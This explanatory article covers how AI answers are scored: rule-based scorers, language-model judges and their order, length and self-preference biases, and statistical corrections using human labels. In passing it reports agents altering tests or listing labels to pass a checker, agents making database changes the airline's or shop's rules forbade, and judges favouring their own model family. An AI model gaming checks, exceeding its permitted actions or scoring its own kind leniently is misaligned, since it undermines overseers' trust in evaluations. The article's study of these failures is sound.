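Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and the scorer accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones. The measured rate is 0.80 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.40, or 50%. With 20,000 independent runs, the 95% confidence interval would be 50% ± 0.7 points, far from the true rate of 60%. More runs average out random variation in the model's answers, but they don't correct the scorer's errors, because a fixed rule scores the same answer the same way every time.

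The scorer also makes models look more alike. A second model with a true rate of 40% would score 35%, so a real gap of 20 points would shrink to 15. The models would still rank in the same order if the scorer's error rates were the same for both, but they may not be. A model that writes decimals where the key has fractions will have more correct answers marked wrong than one that writes fractions.

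### The pull towards questions with keys

Critics also object that automated scoring influences what people test. Questions with answer keys are easy to score, so testers have a reason to write more of them. Developers then have a reason to improve the scores that are widely published, and qualities that no program can check get less attention. The Network's guidance warns evaluators about favoring questions that are easy to score.

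SWE-bench shows how the choice of test questions can depend on which ones already have a scorer. Its tasks come from past code repairs that already had tests. OpenAI points out that people wrote those tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion among contributors, and not as a general standard for solving the problem. The benchmark measures only whether a patch passes the tests, but a maintainer also has to be able to read and extend the code.

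METR's results support part of the criticism. The benchmark's scores were on average 24 points higher than the maintainers' after adjustment for human inconsistency. METR also found signs that the scores were rising faster than maintainers' approval, but this result disappeared when METR included only the leading models of their time. The study shows that a machine-scored test can miss important qualities, but not how strongly such tests influence what developers work on.

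The main reply is that rules need little computing power, give repeatable results and are open to inspection. The off-by-one fault that Xin found has an exact cause and threshold, and a programmer can correct it and rescore old answers. Im's experiment shows that even a very simple rule can be useful. The rule compares whether the task called for a change to the database with whether the agent made one. In 11 of the 120 labelled conversations, the agent made a change that the airline's or shop's rules forbade, such as cancelling a booking that had to stand. The simple rule caught all 11 without using a language model. Small judges wrongly passed ten or 11 of them, and the strongest judge passed six. With the airline's or shop's rules in its instructions, the strongest judge caught all 11 but also failed most of the conversations that people had marked as correct.

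The simple rule had an advantage because it used the benchmark's information on whether a change was due, but it can't detect whether the agent changed the right thing. People found 53 conversations in which the agent's decision about changing the database was wrong in some way. The rule caught only 24 of them, while the full comparison with the expected database caught 40. Im was also one of the two people who labelled the conversations, although neither saw the scorers' verdicts.

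Inspecting a test also takes human time. OpenAI needed at least six engineers per task to find the faults in SWE-bench Verified, after three per task had failed to remove them in 2024. But people have to inspect a test only once before using it on many models, whereas they have to read answers for every model. This is a strong argument for using rules when they can capture the quality that matters, but it doesn't help a company that wants to know whether its advice is good.

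### Making an open task checkable

A program can also score the deposit item without multiple choice. The company could ask "How many days does my landlord have to return the deposit?" and have a program compare the number in the answer with a key. This tests whether the assistant knows the deadline, but not whether it would mention it to a worried tenant who hadn't asked.

The company could also have an agent file a claim on a simulated website for deposit disputes. A program can then compare the claim's address, amount and attached photographs with the expected record. But the test's author has already decided that the tenant should file a claim, and that decision may be the hardest part of the problem. An agent that sensibly suggested writing to the landlord first would fail.

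Rewriting a task can even remove the skill it was meant to test. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark in which models had to work out a general rule from examples. The program checked only whether the model's answer gave the right labels for those examples. On up to 74% of the hard tasks, one model simply listed the labels and gave no general rule. (Agents can also cheat more directly, for instance by altering the tests.)

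Strict format instructions make answers easier to extract, but they also change the test. Zhu and colleagues note that testers often specify a format and treat any departure from it as a genuine failure. This is fair if the answer goes into another program that needs the format, but if a tenant reads the answer on a phone, this scoring counts a harmless difference in format as bad advice.

A tester can instead keep the task open-ended and check only part of the answer. The invented rubric for the deposit item forbids made-up laws, so a program could extract every law the assistant cites and look it up in an official register. The program would wrongly reject a real law cited by a nickname and wrongly accept a real law unrelated to deposits. It could still search all 20,000 answers for made-up laws at very little cost. A person or a judge would then decide whether the rest of the advice is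 sound.

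## Scoring open-ended answers with a language model

A program can confirm that a law exists, but a judge has to decide whether the assistant's advice about the deposit is good. When the judge is a language model, the harness sends it a prompt containing the question, the answer and scoring instructions. The model writes a reply, and a program extracts the verdict.

### What the judge receives and returns

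Testers usually tell the judge to explain its reasoning and then give its verdict in a fixed format, such as a number in double brackets, so that a simple script can extract it. Judges don't always follow the format. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested three judges in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, an early systematic study of language models as judges. GPT-4 always followed the format, but the other two returned an unusable verdict in 1–4% of comparisons.

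A judge can score one answer at a time or compare two and pick the better one. Comparisons pick up small differences better, but the number needed grows quickly with the number of assistants. Comparing every pair of ten assistants takes 45 comparisons per question, while scoring them separately takes only ten scores. Separate scores are also more likely to shift when the tester changes the judge, because nothing fixes what "7 out of 10" means. The company in the invented test has one assistant and 20,000 answers, so it would score them separately. Comparisons would suit a choice between two versions of the assistant.

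A rubric gives the score a definite meaning by replacing one vague question with several narrow ones. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI summaries for medical questions, used 41,180 criteria for 3,474 summaries, with a median of 12 per summary, and sent the judge a separate request for each criterion. At 12 requests per answer, scoring the company's 20,000 answers would take about 240,000 requests.

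### A rubric applied to the deposit item

Suppose a housing lawyer writes four criteria for the deposit item, and the assistant gives this answer:

"Email your landlord and ask him to list every deduction with its cost. Find any pictures of the carpet from the week you moved in. Under the Fair Deposits Act 2014, he has ten days to reply. If he ignores you, you can go to the small claims court."

The answer reads well, but the act is made up.

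| Criterion | Points | Does the answer meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the tenant to ask in writing for a list of deductions | 4 | Yes, since an email is in writing |
| Mentions photographs from move-in day | 3 | Yes, if "the week you moved in" is close enough |
| Explains what to do if the landlord doesn't cooperate | 3 | Yes, it mentions the small claims court |
| Cites a law that doesn't exist | −5 | Yes |

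The answer scores 4 + 3 + 3 − 5, or 5 out of 10. A judge that fails to detect that the act is made up would give it 10. A judge that detects the made-up act and requires photographs from the exact day would give it 2. The rubric narrows the judge's decisions, but the score still depends heavily on the judge's knowledge and how literally it applies the criteria.

Adding up points also lets the good parts of an answer make up for a serious mistake. *Long-Form Tasks* (Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, December 2024) describes a stricter method that the UK's AI Security Institute used for long scientific answers. In one task, a model had to explain how to make a petunia resistant to a pesticide without letting the new gene spread to other plants. The judge went up a scale from 0 to 10 and stopped at the first level whose requirements the answer didn't meet. An answer that scored below 5 lacked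 something essential, so the experiment would fail however good the other steps were.

This method can give the same score to very different answers. Two plans might both score at level 2 because they lack the same component, even though adding it would raise one to level 3 and the other to level 8. The Institute therefore also awarded partial credit for each requirement an answer met. It ran the judge ten times on every answer and reported the median, so that one odd verdict would not decide the score.

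### How often judges agree with experts

When testers check a judge against human labels, they also need to know how often people agree with each other, because a judge can't match two experts who give opposite verdicts.

Zheng and colleagues made this comparison with MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. They asked 58 people, mostly graduate students, to compare answers from six models. On the first part of each question, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time when neither called a tie, while two people agreed 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%, and guessing would have given 33%. Many comparisons were easy because some models were much better than others. GPT-4's agreement with people ranged from about 70% for closely matched pairs of models to nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs.

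Later studies used specialists and harder questions. For medicine, the main source is HealthBench, in which physicians decided whether answers met written criteria. Simple percentage agreement can mislead when one verdict is much more common than the other. In the invented test, a judge that passed all 20,000 answers would agree with the perfect marker about serious errors 99.9% of the time, but it would miss all 20. Medical studies therefore often use the F1 score, which they calculate separately for "met" and "not met":

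F1 = 2 × both ÷ (2 × both + judge only + physician only)

Here "both" is the number of times the judge and the physician both gave that verdict, and the other terms count the times only one of them did. The average of the two F1 scores is called macro-F1 or balanced F1. The judge that passes everything would score about 0.5, because its F1 score for finding serious errors is zero.

*Does the Citation Matter?* reran HealthBench's original judge, GPT-4.1, on 3,000 rows of the physicians' data and got 0.707, almost the same as the 0.709 first reported. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, compared judges with physicians on 52 of the English cases. The judges scored 0.667–0.674 against the physicians, who scored 0.728 against each other.

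OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) covers professional work such as legal documents and sales forecasts. Experts compared a model's work with a human professional's, and a judge based on GPT-5 did the same. If only one called a tie, that counted as half agreement. In *MKA* (2026), people and a judge with access to tools instead graded professional work against specific pass/fail criteria.

*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) covers business decisions. Forty-seven experts wrote 413 questions from their own experience and spent more than 4,000 hours marking answers from six models, with two experts marking each answer. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two people rank the six answers identically and 0 when their rankings are unrelated.

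| Field | Sample | Measure | Judge with experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 52 cases, 852 physician labels | Macro-F1 | 0.667–0.674 | 0.728 |
| Professional work, choosing the better of two | 208 tasks | Agreement | 65.7% | 70.8% |
| Professional work, pass/fail criteria | 50 tasks | Agreement | 96.2% | 99.8% |
| Business decisions | 413 questions | Rank correlation | 0.47–0.51 | 0.34–0.43 |

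The rows use different measures, so only the last two columns of the same row are comparable. Specific criteria seem to make agreement much easier for both people and model judges. On the pass/fail criteria, the judge disagreed with a person only 3.8% of the time, but that was 19 times as often as people disagreed with each other (0.2%).

In the business study, the judge agreed with individual experts more than they agreed with each other. Arnal and colleagues warn against concluding that the judge represents the average expert better than another expert would. On a scale from 1 to 5, the judge gave the best model 4.54 and the worst 2.72, while the experts gave them 4.14 and 3.04. The researchers argue that exaggerating the differences between models raised the judge's correlation with the experts. Human inconsistency may also contribute. Personal tastes and slips affect both rankings when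 two experts are compared, so they lower agreement more than when one expert is compared with a consistent judge. The same effect could explain why GPT-4 did slightly better than people in 2023.

Even with a detailed rubric, a judge can be far too lenient. The AI Security Institute gave experts a small sample of scientific answers that its judge had rated feasible, and the experts downgraded more than 70% of them. Many of these answers proposed a generic vector, the DNA used to carry a new gene into the plant. The rubric required a specific vector, but the judge often passed answers that didn't name one. The experts checked only answers that the judge had passed, so the exercise couldn't show how many good answers the judge had wrongly failed.

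A judge can also be good on one criterion and bad on another. Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with people on 242 customer-service conversations from the telecom and retail industries. The human average was 76–97% of the judges' average on whether the agent used an efficient number of turns, but roughly three to six times the judges' average on two measures of safety in the telecom conversations. All three annotators gave high safety scores, so one person's habits don't explain the gap. Even where the averages are close, people and judges could disagree about individual conversations.

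RAND, a research organisation, found that the rubric-based judges it tried had average errors of 9 to 25 percentage points. Its best judge did about as well as a small pilot group of non-experts, at a tiny fraction of the cost. That accuracy may be enough to rank very different models, but a company deciding whether tenants will get safe advice probably needs to compare the judge's scores with those of housing specialists.

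### Order, length and related models

The UK's AI Security Institute noted in July 2025 that some studies had found systematic biases in judges, including a preference for longer answers, for certain styles and for models of the judge's own family. Running the same judge more often doesn't remove a bias of this kind. (Human labels can help correct an average score, though they don't repair individual verdicts.)

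To measure the effect of answer order, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and showed model judges the two similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in 65% of cases. Claude-v1 did so in 24% and favoured the first answer in 75%. This was a hard test, because even people sometimes couldn't tell the answers apart.

The usual fix is to ask the judge twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and record a tie unless it picks the same answer both times. This doubles the cost. A cheaper method is to choose the order at random, which balances out the bias over many comparisons but leaves individual verdicts unreliable. When Zheng and colleagues added three examples of good judgements to the prompt, GPT-4's consistency rose from 65% to 77.5%, but each request cost four times as much. A judge can also give the same wrong verdict in both orders, which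 a consistency score does not detect.

"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" tested whether judges favor longer answers. It took 23 answers containing numbered lists and put a reworded copy of each list before the original, which added length but no information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time (two cases). These judges are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current models. But the test is easy to repeat, and a company could pad 100 of its assistant's answers in the same way to see whether their scores rise.

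A preference for related models is harder to measure, because a tester can't easily rewrite an answer in another model's style without also changing its quality. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher. GPT-3.5 showed no such preference, and the researchers had too little data to be sure about the other two. *GDPval* allows a better comparison because it also reports how often experts agreed with each other about each model's work. The GPT-5 judge agreed with experts almost that often on work from other companies' models, but fell further short on work from OpenAI's stronger models.

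Testers can choose a judge from a developer whose models they aren't testing, as Arnal and colleagues did. When a judge and a tested model come from the same developer, *JHealthBench-L* also reports the model's rank under a second judge. A change in rank would show that the result depends on the judge, but not which judge was right.

### Wrong answers that sound right

Language model judges can accept a confident wrong answer even when they could have found the right one. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 wrong answers to ten maths questions, each in two orders, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. In one example, it had solved the problem correctly on its own but accepted a wrong answer when shown one.

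Asking GPT-4 to solve each problem before grading reduced the failures to six out of 20. Because the wrong answer was still in the prompt, GPT-4 often repeated the mistake in its own solution. The researchers then had GPT-4 solve each problem in a separate request and used that solution as a reference answer when grading, which reduced the failures to three. The sample is very small, but the method needs only one extra request per problem.

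Scoring against a single reference answer is hard to apply to advice, because the judge may mark down a response that takes a different but equally sensible approach.

### Facts the judge was not shown

A language model judge can't detect some errors from the answer alone. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an assistant that searched for the cost of adding a second floor to a house. It found three passages and replied that they didn't contain enough information to give a figure. A judge given only the reply found no error in three attempts. When it was also given the passages, it identified a price per square foot in one of them.

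Kumar and colleagues, who work at the AI company Hosho, tested this on a larger set of claims with three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty claims a judge flags and the share of sound claims it doesn't flag, so guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the source material and 0.775 to 0.795 with it.

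The judge may not need the whole source. When given only the 11% most relevant to the claims, it found 98% as many errors as it did with the full text. Placing the source among ten irrelevant documents reduced the share of errors found by two to five percentage points. Requiring the judge to cite a numbered sentence for each complaint cut false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer.

Reference answers helped on questions with a single correct answer, but not on news summaries. Seeing the original article raised the judge's precision (the share of its complaints that were justified), but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. With only the reference summary, the judge did no better than with no source at all. The reference seems to be a poor substitute for the article because a good summary can include facts that another good summary leaves out.

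A judge that lacks relevant facts can also make answers worse if a developer uses its comments to revise them. In one experiment, answers satisfied 84% of their instructions before revision, 70% after revision based on comments from a judge that couldn't see those instructions, and 87% when the model was simply told to revise. Kumar and colleagues wrote down detailed predictions in advance, but only 32 of the 81 they tested met the thresholds they had set. The measured differences are therefore more reliable than the broader theory behind them.

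For the deposit item, the judge should see at least the relevant tenancy law, and the lease if the assistant had it. But more information doesn't always make a judge better overall. In Im's experiment, the strongest judge became too strict once it had the company's rules.

### Judges that use tools

If the tester can't supply the facts in advance, the judge may be able to look them up. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reviews judges that search for evidence, run code or inspect files before reaching a verdict. Such a judge could look up the Fair Deposits Act in an official register and find that it doesn't exist. The AI Security Institute's judge of scientific answers couldn't look facts up, and it also occasionally credited an answer with information the answer didn't contain.

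A study by You and colleagues used three benchmarks to compare five judges built around extra checks or discussion, and found uneven gains. Those benchmarks mainly measure whether a judge shares people's preferences, so they may not reward a judge for finding a missing fact. The researchers call for tests designed to reward this. The 96.2% agreement in *MKA* came from a judge with tools, but this figure alone doesn't show how much the tools contributed.

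Tools also introduce new failures. The *GDPval* judge could open files and run Python code, but it had no internet access and couldn't run other programming languages. It also handled sounds other than speech poorly, and missing fonts made some documents display differently. OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 public tasks for reasons like these and doesn't consider the judge a full substitute for experts. A judge that looks up laws in a register could also be misled, for example by searching the wrong country's register.

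### Why several judges can make the same mistake

A tester can ask several judges and take the majority verdict. Suppose each of three judges is wrong about 20% of answers. If their mistakes were independent, the majority would be wrong about

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

or roughly 10%. But if half of each judge's mistakes fall on the same answers, the majority will be wrong about all of those, which make up 10% of the total. It will also be wrong about another 3% or so, where at least two judges happen to slip together. More judges would reduce the 3% but not the 10%.

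Judges from different developers may still make the same mistakes, because they learn from much of the same text and may lack the same recent facts. In the 2023 study, Zheng and colleagues also compared three judges on about 3,000 votes from users of a public website. With ties excluded, the judges agreed with each other 94–96% of the time and with the users 83–87% of the time. Shared mistakes could explain some of this gap, but so could users' individual tastes. Either way, a unanimous panel can still disagree with many people.

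Discussion between judges might expose a mistake that voting would miss, since one judge could point out a fact the others had overlooked. You et al. describe judges that take opposing sides or check different parts of an answer. But if no judge has the missing fact, discussion may only make the wrong verdict sound better supported.

Shared gaps in knowledge matter most when the tested model has information its judges lack. Suppose the assistant correctly mentions a deposit rule that came into force last month, and another assistant invents a similar-sounding rule. The two answers look equally plausible to a judge that has no information about the real rule and can't look it up. The judge may pass both or fail both, and failing both gives the better-informed assistant no credit for its knowledge. You et al. make the same point about new methods that are valid but unfamiliar to the judge.

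An expert's rubric helps the judge only with approaches the expert expected. Pencharz and colleagues found that their judge gave low scores to valid solutions that weren't in the rubric. They could revise the rubric when they noticed this, but most of that work didn't help with the next scientific task. They also found that newer models produced more detailed answers, which revealed problems that earlier answers hadn't.

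Experts and language-model judges both find good answers harder to compare. In *GDPval*, experts agreed most with each other and with the judge on the weaker models, because those models' work was easier to tell apart from a professional's. A judge that tested well on last year's models may therefore do worse on this year's, and testers need new human labels to find out.

### When the experts disagree

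The business experts' correlation of 0.34 on overall preference means that, ignoring ties, two experts put a given pair of answers in the same order about 67% of the time. In *JHealthBench-L*, two physicians had a balanced F1 of 0.756 over 911 items. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.512. A single reference combining their labels had a balanced F1 of 0.858 with one physician and 0.898 with the other, both higher than the physicians' score with each other. It would therefore be misleading to compare a judge's score against such a reference with the physicians' score against each other.

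*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) sets out a fairer comparison. Three senior physicians assess the same 159 answers, and the researchers score each physician against the verdict of the other two. If those two disagree, a fourth decides. The language-model judge is acceptable if its macro-F1 is no lower than the bottom quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its confidence interval includes their average.

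Labelling advice "good" or "bad" assumes that each question has one correct verdict. Two housing advisers might disagree about whether a tenant's first letter asking for money back should threaten court action. One may think the threat will get the money back faster, and the other that it will start an unnecessary fight. Neither has made a mistake, so a single label hides a real difference of opinion.

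*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows how forced choices can distort the comparison. Suppose the advisers and the judge would all rate both labels as reasonable for an answer, but each must pick one. If the advisers pick "bad" and the judge picks "good", their measured agreement is zero even though they would rate the labels the same way. A judge that would rate only "bad" as reasonable would appear to agree with the advisers perfectly.

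The researchers recommend letting people select every label they consider reasonable, or adding a clearly defined "maybe" option. Testers can then compare the judge's labels with the full range of people's opinions. In an experiment where five commercial models rated whether online comments were toxic, the judge selected using the usual methods performed 34% worse than the one selected using a method that allowed for several reasonable labels.

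The company would still have to decide how much disagreement to tolerate. If three out of ten housing lawyers consider an answer harmful, a majority vote would pass it. A more cautious company could fail any answer that at least two in ten object to, but it would then need a judge that can predict the share of lawyers who object, not just the majority view.

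## Correcting model scores with a sample of human labels

Suppose the company in the invented test has decided what counts as a bad answer and runs a language-model judge on all 20,000 replies. The judge flags 12% of them. People then label 500 replies chosen at random, and the company compares their labels with the judge's.

| | People say bad | People say fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 30 | 30 | 60 |
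| Judge passes | 10 | 430 | 440 |
| Total | 40 | 460 | 500 |

People found 40 bad answers, or 8%. The judge flagged 60 answers, or 12%, the same share it flagged in the full set. Of those flags, 30 were false alarms, and the judge missed 10 of the bad answers.

### Why more judge scores don't help

A judge's mistakes would not affect the average if its false alarms and misses cancelled out. Here 30 false alarms against ten misses leave its count 20 too high, which is four percentage points of 500. This gap is the judge's bias:

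bias = false-alarm rate × share of good answers − miss rate × share of bad answers

The judge flags 6.5% of good answers and misses 25% of bad ones. Since 92% of the answers are good and 8% are bad, it overstates the share of bad answers by 0.065 × 0.92 − 0.25 × 0.08, or about 0.04. This bias doesn't depend on the number of answers, so collecting more judge scores would not reduce it, just as more runs don't correct a faulty rule-based scorer.

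A high agreement rate doesn't rule out a large bias. The judge agrees with people on 460 of the 500 answers, or 92%. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show that this level of agreement is compatible with a bias of up to eight points in either direction. If the bias differs between two models, their true scores may have to be more than 16 points apart to guarantee that the judge ranks them correctly. In one experiment, they replaced the MMLU answer key with the answers of Llama 3 70B, which gets 79% of the questions right, and rescored the ten best models. The ranking changed a great deal. A model loses a point whenever it is right and Llama is wrong, which tends to happen more often to better models.

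### Adjusting for false alarms and misses

One correction comes from medicine, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Let c be the judge's catch rate (the share of bad answers it flags) and f its false-alarm rate. Then

flagged share = c × bad share + f × (1 − bad share)

Solving for the bad share gives

bad share = (flagged share − f) ÷ (c − f)

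In the example, this is (0.12 − 0.065) ÷ (0.75 − 0.065), or 8%.

The denominator, c − f, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags good and bad answers equally often. Dividing by it magnifies any error in the measured rates, and the catch rate here was measured on only 40 bad answers. The variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a standard error of 1.77 points for the corrected rate, compared with 1.21 points for an estimate from the 500 labels alone.

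The correction does worse than the labels alone because it uses them only to measure c and f and ignores that 40 of the 500 labeled answers were bad. If the company knew both rates exactly, the standard error would fall to 0.34 points. Almost all the uncertainty therefore comes from the 500 labels, and having the model judge more answers would barely reduce it.

### Subtracting the judge's average error

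Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't need the two error rates. It measures how far the judge is off on average in the labelled sample and subtracts that from the judge's average on the other answers:

corrected rate = judge's average on unlabelled answers − average of (judge − human) on labelled answers

With 1 for bad and 0 for fine, the average difference on the labelled answers is (30 − 10) ÷ 500, or 4 points, and 12% − 4% is again 8%. Its variance is

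variance = Var(judge) ÷ N + Var(judge − human) ÷ n

where N is the 19,500 unlabelled answers and n is the 500 labelled ones. Because N is so large, the first term hardly matters. In the second, the difference is +1 for 6% of answers, −1 for 2% and 0 for the rest, which gives a variance of 0.08 − 0.04², or 0.0784. The human labels have a variance of only 0.08 × 0.92, or 0.0736. The standard error is 1.27 points, so the company would have done slightly better to throw the judge's scores away.

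PPI++, a tuned version, avoids this by deciding how much weight to give the judge:

corrected rate = human average + λ × (judge's average on unlabelled answers − judge's average on labelled answers)

A λ of 0 ignores the judge, and a λ of 1 gives plain PPI. The term in brackets shows whether the labelled sample happened to be unusual. Suppose the judge had flagged 13% of the unlabelled answers but still 12% of the labelled ones. The labelled sample would then probably contain slightly too few bad answers. Plain PPI would add the whole point and report 9%. The best λ depends on how closely the judge follows the human labels:

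λ = Cov(judge, human) ÷ ((1 + n/N) × Var(judge))

This is about 0.47 in the example, so PPI++ would add only half a point and report 8.5%. With the best λ, the variance is

variance = Var(human) ÷ n × (1 − ρ² ÷ (1 + n/N))

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. Here ρ² is 0.327, and the standard error falls to 1.00 points.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
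|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 20,000 answers | 12% | 0.23 points | 11.5–12.5% |
| 500 human labels alone | 8% | 1.21 points | 5.6–10.4% |
| Adjusting for error rates | 8% | 1.77 points | 4.5–11.5% |
| Plain PPI | 8% | 1.27 points | 5.5–10.5% |
| PPI++ | 8% | 1.00 points | 6.0–10.0% |

The company would need about 734 human labels to get the same precision without a judge. The 20,000 judge scores are therefore worth about 234 extra human labels, and an unlimited number of judge scores would be worth about 243.

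Chen and colleagues prove that this order holds for all yes/no scores. With large samples, plain PPI always has lower variance than the error-rate adjustment unless the judge is perfect, and no standard method that makes the same assumptions can have lower variance than PPI++. In their simulations, PPI++ intervals were typically 35–55% narrower than those of plain PPI. For judges that were right 60% of the time, the error-rate adjustment gave intervals about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

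Chen and colleagues also tried the methods on real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two answers. The votes compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models, and they kept a tenth of the votes as labels, about 40 to 50 per pair. GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o-mini served as judges. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% interval from GPT-5.2's uncorrected verdicts nearly always contained Claude's true win rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4o-mini's interval never contained it, and neither judge's interval ever contained the true rate against Qwen3-235B. PPI++ intervals contained the true rate about as often as they should have and were 27 to 30 percentage points wide. The error-rate adjustment's intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, nearly the whole range from 0% to 100%.

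By the simple formula, 41 to 49 labels alone would give an interval about 24 to 26 points wide. The judges in this test were weak, with a Youden's J between about 0.14 and 0.46, and they seem to have added little or nothing to the labels. The correction still stopped the judges' bias from producing a confident wrong answer.

### The factor-of-two limit

When N is very large, the formula for PPI++ says that a judge can stretch the labels by at most

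1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can do better with yes/no scores and randomly chosen labels. In their main theorem, they prove that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the tested model is right. In that case, the judge can at most halve the number of labels needed, however many answers it scores.

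A useless judge that never flags anything still agrees with people on 92% of the assistant's answers, because 92% are fine. Each correct flag raises that agreement and each false alarm lowers it. So if a judge that does flag answers agrees with people on 92% or less, at least half of its flags must be false alarms. Finding out how many of the flagged answers are really bad requires human labels.

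The judge in the example is exactly on this boundary, with 92% agreement and 30 correct flags out of 60. Its ρ² of 0.327 limits the factor to at most 1.49. The best possible judge with the same agreement would catch all 40 bad answers and raise 40 false alarms, giving a factor of only 1.84. This best-case factor approaches two only as bad answers become very rare.

Even a judge that often agrees with people can be useless. If people flagged 8% of the answers, a judge that flagged 8% at random would have no bias and would agree with them about 85% of the time, but its correlation with their labels would be zero. When researchers publish only an agreement rate, readers can't work out how much human labeling the judge can replace.

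The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The labels are a random sample, and the method doesn't use the content of the prompts to decide how far to trust each score.
- The method is unbiased, so its estimates are right on average.
- Judging an answer is about as hard as producing one, which is why it makes sense to compare the judge's agreement with the model's accuracy.

Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible factor for real models. On MMLU, they used the answers of GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B as substitute answer keys. The factor stayed below two, often well below, except when strong judges scored Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge and expert votes as the labels, the factor came close to two for some models but never reached it.

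They also replaced the judge's yes-or-no answers with the probability it gave to each answer, to capture its uncertainty, and this helped in every case. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the factor slightly exceeded two for a model about five points less accurate, but stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5. Earlier studies of PPI had rarely found a gain of more than 50%. In 2018, a similar method using automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE gained only about 10%.

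All these models are now old, but the theorem is about how a judge compares with the model it scores, so it still applies when both improve. It matters most for the newest models, because a tester may have no better model to use as a judge. Judges also need to be more accurate as models make fewer mistakes. If serious errors occur in 0.1% of answers, a judge has to agree with people on more than 99.9% of answers to avoid the limit. At that error rate, a random sample of 500 labeled answers would contain no serious errors about 61% of the time, and the tester then couldn't measure how many the judge misses.

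### Ways past the limit

The most direct way past the limit is to use a better judge. If the judge made only five false alarms and five misses on the 500 labelled answers, it would agree with the human labels 98% of the time, and PPI++ would make the 500 labels as useful as about 1,840. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that makes half as many errors as the tested model can make the labels as useful as up to four times as many. Such a judge is most realistic where checking is easier than answering, for example when it can look up every cited law in a register.

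The company can also choose more carefully which answers people label. Judging from the first 500 labels, about half of the flagged answers are bad, but only 2.3% of the others are. The flagged group is much less certain, so it deserves more labels than its 12% share. If people labelled about 157 random flagged answers and 343 random unflagged ones, the company could estimate the bad share in each group and combine them:

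bad share = 0.12 × bad share of flagged answers + 0.88 × bad share of unflagged answers

The standard error would be about 0.86 points, the same as 990 labels chosen at random from the whole set would give. That is nearly twice the 500 labels that people actually wrote, whereas PPI++ on a simple random sample was equivalent to only 734. The company would need only a rough idea of both shares beforehand, since splitting the labels evenly between the groups would still give a standard error of about 0.92 points.

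Testers can also use earlier labels to choose which item people label next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, a 2026 paper, notes that most corrections assume a fixed sampling scheme and that only recent ones remain valid when items are chosen this way. A tester who applied the ordinary formulas to such labels could get an interval that is too narrow.

Another approach accepts a little bias to reduce random error. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate together with the judge's catch rate and false-alarm rate, and keeps the judge's two rates within limits calculated from the labels. In the example, the limits would be roughly 66–81% for the catch rate and 5–8% for the false-alarm rate. These limits rule out estimates that fit the data but give the judge implausible rates,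 which can easily happen when labels are scarce.

The limits are 75% intervals, so about one in four will miss the true rate and bias the estimate. In return, the method reduced the mean squared error, which counts both bias and random error, by up to about 9%. A version that treated the judge's confident and unconfident verdicts separately reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest competing method, which is equivalent to having 1.4 times as many labels, on top of the gain from the other corrections. Dorner's theorem doesn't cover the method because it is biased, and in a favourable case the total gain might exceed a factor of two. But these are the best results, mostly with few labels, and they don't suggest that a tester could manage with a tenth of the labels.

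Combining several judges may also work better than using any one of them. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) compared keeping only the most accurate judges from a large panel with keeping them all and using human labels or answer keys to learn how much each vote should count. The panel included language models and models trained to score answers. Keeping all the judges usually gave better estimates of the probability that a particular answer was the better of two. On RewardBench 2, a set of 1,865 comparisons, the average penalty for misplaced confidence was 0.006 with all 174 judges and 0.013 with the best five.

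A weak judge can help because its errors may follow a pattern. Only a judge that is right exactly half the time adds no information. If human labels show that a judge is right 30% of the time, reversing its verdicts makes it as informative as one that is right 70% of the time.

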